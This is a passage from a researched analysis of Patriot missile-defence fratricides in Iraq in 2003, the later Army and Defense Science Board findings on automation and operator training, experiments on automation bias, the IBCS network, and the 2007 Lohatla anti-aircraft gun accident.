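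Each country's account put more weight on the other's equipment. The British account is more convincing. The accident would not have happened without the transponder failure, but transponders fail in every war, and a battery that mistakes an aircraft descending to an airfield without a transponder signal for a missile will eventually shoot one down.

### Who fired at the Tornado, and how long the crew had

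The board used "autonomous" in the Army's sense, to describe a battery without a direct link to its headquarters. Accounts of the Tornado's loss, such as Flight International (2004), often say the battery was in "autonomous mode", which can be misread to mean that a computer fired by itself.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, needed human approval for each engagement, and fired because the operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification. The board does not name the mode, but its account fits his. In it, the crew queried the track, had time to decide and then launched the missile. The board also criticises the crew's training to engage early, which would have mattered much less if the computer had made the decision.

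Other evidence points towards automatic fire. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in 2003 in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called the batteries' operating protocol "largely automatic". But Patriot has a separate automatic setting for ballistic missiles, so a battery could have been ready to fire on a Scud by itself and still have needed approval to fire on an anti-radiation missile. These general statements don't show that this battery fired automatically, and the evidence for semi-automatic mode is much stronger.

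But the approval was a weak safeguard. The crew checked the track with an IFF query, and the computer had already classified the track as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply. The crew's check therefore seemed to confirm the classification without adding any evidence. An independent check would have required another source, such as battalion headquarters or a list of returning aircraft. Without one, and with training that encouraged automation bias, the operator had little reason to doubt the classification.

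The sources also differ on the time available. The board put it at about one minute, and the press repeated that figure. Hawley, in his 2007 paper for the Army Research Laboratory, gave less than ten seconds.

The board's figure is better supported. Its investigators had the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage, statements from British and American witnesses, and information from the U.S. Army. Hawley gives his figure in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although the computer had classified the Tornado as a different kind of missile. His figure deserves some weight because his team read documents from the official inquiries, some of them classified. The two figures may measure different things, if the crew had a minute to decide but took only a few seconds, though neither Hawley nor the board says this.

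The Times's figure of one minute's flying time cannot be right. It placed the Tornado 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit, so the aircraft would have been flying at 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound, as it came in to land. At a more likely 250 m/s (about 560 miles an hour), it would have needed over 100 seconds to cover the distance.

In a minute, the crew could have called the neighbouring battery, for example, or watched to see whether the track behaved like an aircraft. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the crew's radar while they waited. The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado, which is strong evidence that waiting would have saved the aircraft. The crew had no way of knowing that, and had trained to fire without waiting.

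### The F-16 that fired first, 24 March

The following day, a U.S. Air Force F-16 hit a Patriot radar with a real anti-radiation missile, a weapon built to destroy radars. The jet was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf, in central Iraq, when the radar locked on to it. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the pilot fired an AGM-88 and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. An unnamed defence official, quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), said that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

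The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar belonged to a Patriot, according to Trench Art's article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Coyle said that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi and had done the right thing. Another F-16 pilot was less apologetic, saying that Patriots had been locking on to American jets regularly and that the Army now had one fewer radar to do it with. Many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater danger than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile.

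It is unclear whether the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it had locked on in preparation for a shot, but gave no evidence that this was the purpose of the lock. Patriot also tracks aircraft it does not engage, so a radar lock alone is weak evidence that a shot was coming. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising the battery while it was in automatic mode. StrategyPage named no source, and no official statement confirms the story.

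The pilot was in much the same position as the crew that had shot down the Tornado. In each case, an instrument indicated an immediate threat, and the person reading it fired on an ally in what seemed to be self-defence. If Coyle was right to excuse the pilot, the crew should be excused for the same reason. The pilot's attack also suggests that one mistaken engagement can lead to another, since pilots who fear a battery may be quicker to attack it. Central Command said it was investigating the incident to find changes in procedure that would protect both pilots and Patriot crews.

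### The F/A-18, 2 April

According to Hawley, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but had their launchers put on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. He believes commanders wanted a "second look" at each target before firing.

The arrangement let the computer calculate an engagement at the speed of automatic mode but required a person to act before a launch. It would also have seemed less drastic than switching to semi-automatic mode, which the Army considered too slow for ballistic missiles.

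By 2 April, the 5-52 battalion had moved north to the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to Baghdad, to protect American troops. Intelligence briefings had predicted attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads. Just after midnight, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission.

According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy, an E-3 radar plane was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown aircraft, and it did not match its tracks to the E-3's. The correct identification was therefore available to the battalion but was not attached to the tracks its crews were using. Patriot then displayed a ballistic missile due to land in the area the battalion was defending.

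According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported the missile and judged that it was heading for the battery itself. This agreement made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

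This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The batteries used the same kind of radar and scanned the same piece of sky, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each battery has a one in 100 chance of displaying a false missile in a given hour. If the errors are independent, the chance that both will do so in the same hour is one in 10,000, and a second report is excellent confirmation. If the same interference or software fault affects both batteries, the second false report will nearly always accompany the first, and the chance stays close to one in 100. The E-3's report came from a different kind of sensor and would have been a better check.

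The battalion's tactical director, an officer at the command centre, then ordered the battery to "Bring your launchers to ready." The battery complied, and a few seconds later it launched two interceptors. White saw them and tried to evade, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds, according to his father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (2004). The soldiers' screens indicated that they had destroyed a ballistic missile, and Riggs reports that the soldiers were euphoric. White's jet had fallen into a lake near Karbala. His wingman returned safely to the carrier.

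### Whether the false missile was White's jet

The sources agree that there was no ballistic missile, but they disagree about what the radar detected. CNA says that Patriot misclassified one of the jets. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track with no object behind it. In his account, the interceptors flew to where the missile was supposed to be, switched on their seekers, and found White's jet instead.

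The two errors need different remedies. A correct identification, such as the E-3's, might have saved White if Patriot had misclassified his jet. But if the track was false and separate from the jet, the battery would still have fired at the false missile track beside it, even if every screen had correctly marked his aircraft as a friend.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed an explanation that could connect the two accounts. He suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, which produced false targets, and that the computers had then associated these with real aircraft nearby. He also said that interceptors had made large changes of course to reach the jets, which fits Hawley's description. The Army had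 deployed 40 Patriot batteries and its allies another 22. John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org said the Army had never planned for so many to operate so close together.

Interference is a plausible cause. Riggs saw the false tracks before the war, and Hawley had studied the official inquiries. But in his 2007 paper Hawley describes the F/A-18 as misclassified and does not mention a separate track, and the summary Central Command released gave no technical explanation. According to Riggs, who had heard soldiers complain that the battalion's data recorders often broke down, none of them was working. Investigators had to rely heavily on what people remembered, as they had after the 1991 war, when Patriot had no built-in recorders.

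### How the safeguard failed

The standby arrangement failed because it kept the launchers from firing but left the computer in automatic mode. In that mode, the battery would fire at any target that met the criteria for a ballistic missile once a launcher was at ready. After the false track met those criteria, only the launchers' standby status prevented a launch.

The same order therefore had different effects depending on the mode.

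| Launchers | Semi-automatic mode, target waiting | Automatic mode, target waiting |
|---|---|---|
| On standby | Nothing fires | Nothing fires |
| At ready | Nothing fires until an operator approves | The system fires unless someone stops it |

According to Hawley, the tactical director gave the order only to prepare for a shot, which is all it would have done in semi-automatic mode. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

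Nothing fires in either mode while the launchers are on standby, so the two modes look alike. Someone could run the battalion for days without any reminder that the batteries were in automatic mode. The difference became visible only when a launcher returned to ready and there was a target to engage, which was too late to discover it.

The wording of the order also hid the difference. Someone who gives an order to engage names a target and knows that a missile will follow. "Bring your launchers to ready" refers only to equipment, so neither the director nor the soldiers who carried out the order had to state that they were about to fire, or at what.

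The safeguard worked only if the operator examined the track before readying the launchers. Time pressure also made this less likely. Someone who believes that a missile is seconds away has good reason to ready the launchers at once and examine the track while they are coming up, and in most systems that would be the careful thing to do. CNA found that the operator gave the order without looking at the track's data, and had not been monitoring the information that identified the jets as friendly.

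That data could have exposed the mistake. Riggs describes a console tab that would have shown whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. He says Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, or roughly 1,000 m/s, which is about four times the speed of a cruising jet. But if Hawley is right that the track was false, the tab might have shown a speed consistent with a missile.

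Soldiers broke procedures for returning launchers to ready, according to the Central Command summary quoted by NBC News. The summary did not specify which procedures. If they required someone to check the target or the firing mode first, following them might have saved White, and the people who skipped them were partly at fault. Following them would not have helped if they covered only who could give the order.

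The accounts differ on the order. NBC quotes the summary as saying that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status". This is close to Hawley's version and to CNA's, in which the operator told the battery to switch to "operate". The Washington Post wrote that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but that is a reporter's paraphrase, and it presents what was probably an order to prepare as a deliberate decision to fire. The quoted wording is better evidence, and both Hawley and CNA say that the system fired automatically.

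An Army board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and clearly hindsight. The crew had less than ten seconds, if White's father was right about the time, and had no idea a jet was involved. Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone.

CNA uses the case to argue that people make mistakes even when they are part of the decision, while Hawley uses it to show how hard it is to supervise automation. Both points are fair, but neither quite fits, because it is hard to say that anyone decided to fire. The director controlled the last step before launch but did not know it was the last. Of the Patriot shootdowns, this one can most fairly be called automatic, although it required a human order.

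### The crews that waited

Riggs also describes two occasions when crews did not fire. He had left the battalion by then and relied on unnamed Army sources, so these accounts are less reliable than his account of what he saw in Kuwait. His sources also told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but the British board found that it had appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

The first occasion came moments after White's death, when the symbol for the other F/A-18 also changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. The battery had orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were farther back, and they examined the target's flight data and did not fire.

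The next day, Echo Battery, which Riggs identifies as the unit that had shot White down, saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screens at once. It had lost contact with the command centre, which gave it authority to fire on its own. Its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Fifteen real missiles arriving together would have been a saturation attack. If the battery had been in automatic mode with its launchers at ready, it could have fired at many of these false tracks before anyone worked out what they were. The officers' distrust of their screens probably saved lives that day. But officers who have learned to ignore 15 false missiles may also ignore 15 real ones, so the troops they were protecting were left with much less of a defence.

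### Restrictions on Patriot

According to Trench Art, for the rest of the war commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The ban may have been the earlier standby order, loosely described, or a new order that closed the gap. Using unencrypted IFF was a sensible compromise while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, because there was little risk of an enemy aircraft posing as a friendly one. However, it would protect a jet only from batteries that had loaded the right codes, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded them.

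After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, made the most drastic change. It withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This addressed the causes of both accidents. The Tornado's crew had died because a battery could fire in self-defence on its own judgement, and White because an order within a single battalion was enough to launch.

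Requiring Air Force approval before firing removed much of the protection against ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to obtain approval, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". On Bertuccelli's rough timings for an Al Samoud missile, the other steps of an engagement leave between 80 and 190 seconds of its flight for a request to reach the Air Force, someone there to consider it, the answer to come back and the interceptor to reach its target. That might be enough time for one missile if the battery detected the launch at once and every link worked, but probably not for several missiles together.

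A battery that had lost its communications could not request approval to fire, so a rule requiring approval amounted to a ban on firing. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its headquarters, and Echo Battery reportedly lost its link the day after White's death. Under such a rule, these batteries could not have defended themselves against a real anti-radiation missile, although Iraq never used one against coalition ground forces.

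Patriot had provided some protection until then. By Hawley's count, American batteries made 11 engagements during the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two shot down friendly aircraft. Army commanders said the first interception, on 20 March, had protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Independent experts wanted to see data before accepting the Army's figures, because its early claims from 1991 had proved much too high.

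The Air Force's rule was never tested, because Patriot units did not fire again during the invasion and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

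## What the investigations found and what the Army changed after 2003

After the invasion, two groups studied whether the Patriot shootdowns came from bad luck or from a fault in how the system worked. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board met from August 2003 to June 2004. The Army Research Laboratory began its own study in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss. Both groups blamed the system's design and the Army's use of it more than the crews, and wanted operators to have more control over engagements.

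### Three shortfalls in a successful defence

The task force's full report is secret, but the Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary that calls Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine harmed coalition forces. The board counted eight of the interceptions as successes because other sensors had observed them well enough, and it judged the ninth a probable success. The Army's evidence for its 1991 claims was much weaker. The missiles in 2003 were also easier targets, since they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had.

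The board found that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode then in use, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the will to fix it. It recommended a repair and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

It also found that Patriot batteries, radar planes and Aegis ships lacked the links and software to exchange data and match up their tracks, although people tended to assume that they did so. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". The F/A-18 shootdown fits this description, since a radar plane had identified the jet correctly but the Patriot crews' tracks still showed it as unknown.

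Finally, the board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was a poor match for the war. It accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but Iraq fired nine missiles at defended areas in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

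Commentators disagreed about whether giving operators more control would mean fewer interceptions. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without adding much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hoped that the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations, and thought Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, said correctly that the board had confirmed that the system performed as designed, but some of the board's criticism was of the design itself.

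### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The board counted more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, most of a computer's alarms can be false even if it is very accurate.

Suppose that Patriot's computer recognised every missile, but mistook one friendly flight in a thousand (0.1 per cent) for a missile. Over the whole war it would flag 41 friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, so the share of alarms that were real would be

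9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × 0.001) = 9 ÷ 50 = 18%

Fewer than one in five of the missile symbols an operator saw would represent a real missile. For 95 per cent of the alarms to be real, the computer could mistake no more than 0.474 friendly flights for missiles in the entire war (9 ÷ 9.474 = 95 per cent), or about one in every 86,500 flights.

Now suppose that 30 missiles arrive together while 30 friendly aircraft are in the air.

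| | Iraq in 2003 | Invented mass raid |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 30 |
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 30 |
| Friends flagged at a 0.1% error rate | 41 | 0.03 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 18% | 99.9% |
| Highest error rate at which 95% of alarms are real | 1 in 86,500 | 1 in 19 |

The computer is no more accurate in the raid than it was in Iraq, but its alarms are more likely to be correct because missiles make up half of what is in the sky. Having an operator check each alarm would almost never reveal a mistake and would take time that the defenders do not have. Automatic fire therefore suits a saturation attack much better than it suited Iraq.

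Pilots would still be in danger during the raid, because with an error rate of one in 19, the computer would mistake between one and two of the 30 aircraft for missiles. A commander might accept those errors to stop 30 missiles, but each pilot's risk would be about a thousand times greater than in 2003, when Patriots shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights.

These figures count each flight as one chance for a mistake, but about 60 batteries were watching, and the board thought they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of 0.1 per cent per observation would produce a thousand false alarms for every million observations. The figures also rest on the assumptions that the computer never misses a missile and that its errors are unrelated. In practice, interference can put many false missiles on a screen at once, whether or not any aircraft are there. Debris and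 crowding in a real raid might also raise the error rate. The arithmetic shows why the number of friendly aircraft matters so much, but it does not estimate Patriot's actual accuracy.

In the Army's own assessment, two of the 11 American engagements were fratricides, a rate of 18 per cent that Hawley calls unacceptable. The worked example also produced 18 per cent, but that was the share of alarms that were right, and the match is a coincidence. The Army's percentage rests on very few shots, and one shootdown fewer would have cut it to 10 per cent. It also reflects what crews did as well as what the computer displayed. Crews held fire on some false missiles, so the computer must have been wrong more than twice.

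Even when real missiles are rare, firing may be the better choice, because a missed missile can kill far more people than a mistaken shootdown. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. In the example with 50 alarms, firing at everything would kill 82 people if each of the 41 aircraft carried two. Ignoring everything would let nine missiles through, which would be worse if they killed more than about nine people each. A commander with only those two choices might well fire. But a crew can often check a track first, which is most useful when most alarms are false and the missiles come one at a time.

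### From the design to the crew

In an email that Hawley quotes, General Vane had described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that operators were not taking in what their screens showed and had an "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the Army's air defence branch had reached the point where such accidents were almost inevitable. He did not want another account of each shootdown, since the boards of inquiry had already covered those.

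Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train. It concluded that the causes formed a chain that began years before the war with what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated many tasks and expected operators to handle whatever the computer could not. They paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

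The next links in the chain were that Patriot misclassified tracks in operational tests, and that in the years after 1991 training was by rote and crews were inexperienced. Developers tried to fix the misclassification with technical remedies, such as artificial intelligence and ways to recognise an aircraft that does not reply to IFF, but these did not solve it. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

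An operator who accepted a false missile report was doing what the Army had taught. Hawley also thinks the Army drifted into this situation. Each upgrade added some automation, until the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it. Training, procedures and staffing did not change to match.

This account is persuasive, but it explains the shootdowns after the fact without testing the explanation. Hawley had been warning about automatic mode since 1992, so he was likely to find what he had predicted. The Defense Science Board's separate study supports him on both automation and training. It recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises", the opposite of a rote drill. Neither group could establish how much each cause contributed. Better training might have led the crew that fired on the Tornado to wait, for example, but it would not have repaired the aircraft's IFF or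 given the battery a direct link to headquarters.

In October 2004, the laboratory made two main recommendations: that the Army reconsider which decisions to leave to the computer, so that soldiers made the final decision to fire, and that it make its crews much more expert.

### Why people are poor supervisors

Supervising an automatic system is demanding, even though it involves less to do than operating one. Staying vigilant through long quiet stretches is a strain, and Hawley points out that a more automated system tends to have more components, each with its own status to monitor.

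When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out what is happening before acting. This takes longer for someone who has been watching a computer make decisions than for someone who has been making them. Over months, operators also lose skills they no longer practise. Simulators can help, but the situations where a human is most needed are rare and strange, so they are hard to rehearse.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, is easier to study in an experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each.

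After answering, participants usually received advice said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was correct, so participants could not safely rely on it.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They presumably switched more often than that when the advice contradicted them, since they had little reason to change when it agreed. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge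 corrects this.

Changing an answer is not always a mistake, however, since some of the advice was right. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice aircraft (53 per cent), when guessing would have given about half. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had been to university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers about half as often, 6.5 per cent of the time on average against 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar gap.) The cadets also responded more to how well tested the adviser was. They changed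 their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the civilians' rates were almost the same for both.

The experimenters think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Skill is another likely explanation, since the cadets got 77 per cent of their practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did better in practice were less likely to switch answers. If skill is the main reason, the result supports Hawley's demand for expert crews more than it supports general lessons about AI.

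These experiments tested human judgement under easier conditions than Patriot operators face. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, so they had little time to get bored, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Participants also gave their own answer before they heard any advice, whereas a Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view. Asking operators to judge a track before they see the label might reduce the bias, but it would take seconds that they may not have.

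Making the computer more accurate can also make its supervisor worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a Patriot computer met the standard of one error in 86,500 flights, and its battery saw 100 friendly flights a day, the crew would see a friendly aircraft misidentified as a missile about once every 865 days. Many operators would never see such an error, and those who did would have had years of evidence that the computer was right.

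### When too little trust is the danger

Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts automatic fire against a mass missile raid. He warns that even in automatic mode, operators could be overwhelmed if they don't trust the system enough to let it work. An operator who keeps stopping the system to examine tracks may save one aircraft but let several missiles through.

Kahn and colleagues offer USS Vincennes as an example of the same error, writing that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. That goes further than the Navy's own inquiry. The ship's computers held accurate data but had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. The crew would have done better to trust its instruments, but that is different from letting the computer decide.

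A crew therefore has to trust the system a great deal in a mass raid and much less on a day with one missile and hundreds of friendly aircraft. It has to judge which situation it is in mainly from the screen. In April 2003, one battery reportedly saw 15 false missiles on its screen, which looked like a saturation attack. The case for automatic fire in a raid thus depends on outside confirmation that the raid is real.

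Hawley says crews should use automation only if they accept that it will sometimes be wrong, learn from experience when to rely on it, and train on hard cases. He compares this to the wariness of people who run nuclear submarines or aircraft carrier decks, whose organisations expect surprises and look for small errors before they grow. He judged that Patriot units still did not meet that standard in 2017.

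### What the Army changed, and the test that went wrong

Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire. It put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and instructors taught soldiers how to question the computer's classification and identification of a track. The Air Force, which had taken authority over Patriot shots in April 2003, still held it when Hawley wrote in January 2017.

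The Army also tried to move firing decisions from the small crew in a battery's control station to a larger team, with a better view of the air traffic, at the battalion command post. It designed a Fire Coordination Center for this team, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The designers had to show that the team could make better decisions and still make them fast enough.

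The Army tested the centre in 2006, along with new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, that was meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" in the test. The shots were simulated, but the errors resembled those of 2003. Tracks disappeared or failed to match, and units lost their network connections.

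The test does not prove that the new centre was a bad idea, because the crew was poorly trained and nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to the equipment. Hawley's team had warned beforehand that the soldiers were completing their training events without reaching the required standard. He still faced "enormous pressure" to support releasing the software on the promise of later fixes. The release request mostly omitted the human problems.

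The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reached a similar conclusion about the soldiers in its account of the test, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2007). It found that the software increased some operators' workload and, for some tasks, required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Patriot shared information with other air defence systems markedly better than in the last demonstration, in 2002, though some problems remained.

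Testers also had trouble reproducing what had gone wrong in Iraq. DOT&E had reported in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* (2004) that the Army's only flight simulator could test just one battery at a time, and had recommended exercises with many types of friendly aircraft. The 2006 test had the same limit, and DOT&E wrote that year that the Army could not properly evaluate a whole battalion until it had a second simulator. The F/A-18 shootdown had involved two batteries and a battalion headquarters that reinforced one another's mistake, so a test of one battery would have left out an important part of what happened.

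According to Hawley, problems with equipment were more likely to be fixed than problems with people. If a test revealed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored the work. When the problem was poor training, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible but could not require them to reply. The Army also treated soldiers' performance in tests as a support issue, separate from the performance of the system. It did try new training methods with 5-52, the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley called this a tentative first step.

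The training problem persisted through several more versions of the software. In 2014 DOT&E reported that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, that there was no money to fix it, and that managers had decided to accept the risk to the coming operational test. In 2017 Patriot hit all five targets in the flight tests of Post-Deployment Build 8, but DOT&E found the training inadequate, as it had in the three previous operational tests of Patriot software. DOT&E also still wanted exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon a crew had mistaken the Tornado for.

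Hawley's account from the same year helps explain the lack of progress. The Army had added new material to old courses without making them much longer, and routine transfers moved soldiers out of the control station before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### New IFF and a shared picture

The equipment has changed more than the training. In February 2004, the Defense Science Board's task force heard a briefing on Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode that succeeded Mode 4. The software that the Army tested in 2016 and 2017 was meant to improve Patriot's Mode 5 equipment and identification in general, and to reduce false tracks.

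A more reliable IFF mode addresses the board's first complaint by reducing the number of friendly aircraft that fail to reply. It would not have helped the Tornado if its IFF had lost power, or the F/A-18 if the missile track was false and separate from the jet.

The Army has built the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that connects radars and launchers, to deal with the isolation of Patriot batteries. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, describes how it combines data from many sensors into a single air picture shared across the network. A unit can then use a target track from one radar to fire a weapon that belongs to another. Williams is the technical director of the office that manages IBCS, and his account emphasises its strengths.

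The Army is still introducing IBCS in 2026. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Center supports battle command system from lab to field* expects every Patriot battalion to have it eventually. In the U.S. Army's *Army to bolster Patriot fleet with additional battalions*, a general proposed giving IBCS and a new radar that covers every direction to all 15 Patriot battalions the Army had at the time. EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (2025) reports that production equipment was on its way to Europe and the Indo-Pacific by October 2025. Poland is ahead of some American units and has declared its IBCS-equipped Patriots fully operational, according to the U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system*.

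Heavy use of Patriot slows the move to IBCS because a battalion has to come home before it can convert, an official told Defense Daily when the Army was preparing its second and third IBCS battalions. The difficulty has presumably grown since. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses*, from August 2026, describes the Army's air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in American history.

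The public evidence on how well IBCS works is limited. In October 2025 soldiers used it to hit two manoeuvring cruise missiles in the final event of an operational test, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*. That is useful evidence about interception, but little evidence about whether IBCS can pick out nine missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The Pentagon's main evaluation, from March 2023, is secret. In its report for 2024, DOT&E left that evaluation unchanged and told the Army to finish correcting the deficiencies and demonstrate that the corrections worked. The following year it reported that the new radar, which will feed data into IBCS, would undergo more operational testing in 2026.

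If IBCS works as intended, it would address one of the clearest failures of 2003, because Patriot crews would have seen the radar plane's identification of the F/A-18. It might not have saved the Tornado, because the network cannot help a battery that is unable to connect to it. The network can also spread mistakes. If it misidentifies a friendly jet, every crew may see the same wrong symbol, and an operator who calls another unit to check may only hear the error repeated.

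## Written rules on automatic defensive fire, 2007–2026

After 2003 the U.S. Army changed how it used one weapon. The Pentagon, and later governments at the United Nations, also tried to write general rules for weapons that can fire without human approval. People who argue about those rules often cite an accident on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, an army training centre in South Africa, where an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded 15.

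### The gun at Lohatla

The gun was a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, one of eight standing 20 m apart in a line facing north. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), technicians had just repaired it, and the soldiers were using live ammunition in an exercise for the first time.

One of the first reports, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), said that the "computerised" gun swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until it had emptied both 250-round magazines, while an officer tried to stop it. A few days later the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second. These accounts cannot both be right. Guns of this type fire roughly 1,100 shells a minute from both barrels combined, so emptying the magazines would take about 27 seconds, while an eighth of a second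 is enough for two or three shells. That seems very few for 24 casualties. The difference matters because someone might reach a switch within 27 seconds but could not react within an eighth of a second.

The cause was also disputed. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) mentioned a software glitch as one early theory. MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* quoted an army spokesman who assumed a mechanical problem, but also a claim that South Africa had rushed its weapons programmes in the 1990s because funding came one year at a time. Sowetan (2007) reported that in December a soldiers' union demanded that the army withdraw all similar guns until independent ballistics experts had certified them.

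In January 2008 an army board of inquiry and a police investigation both blamed a mechanical fault. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that they ruled out software and human negligence. The board traced the failure to the lever that switches the gun between turning by hand and turning by motor. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that a retired major general had led the board, so it was hardly the independent inspection the union wanted. But the police reached the same conclusion, and no comparable evidence supports the software theory.

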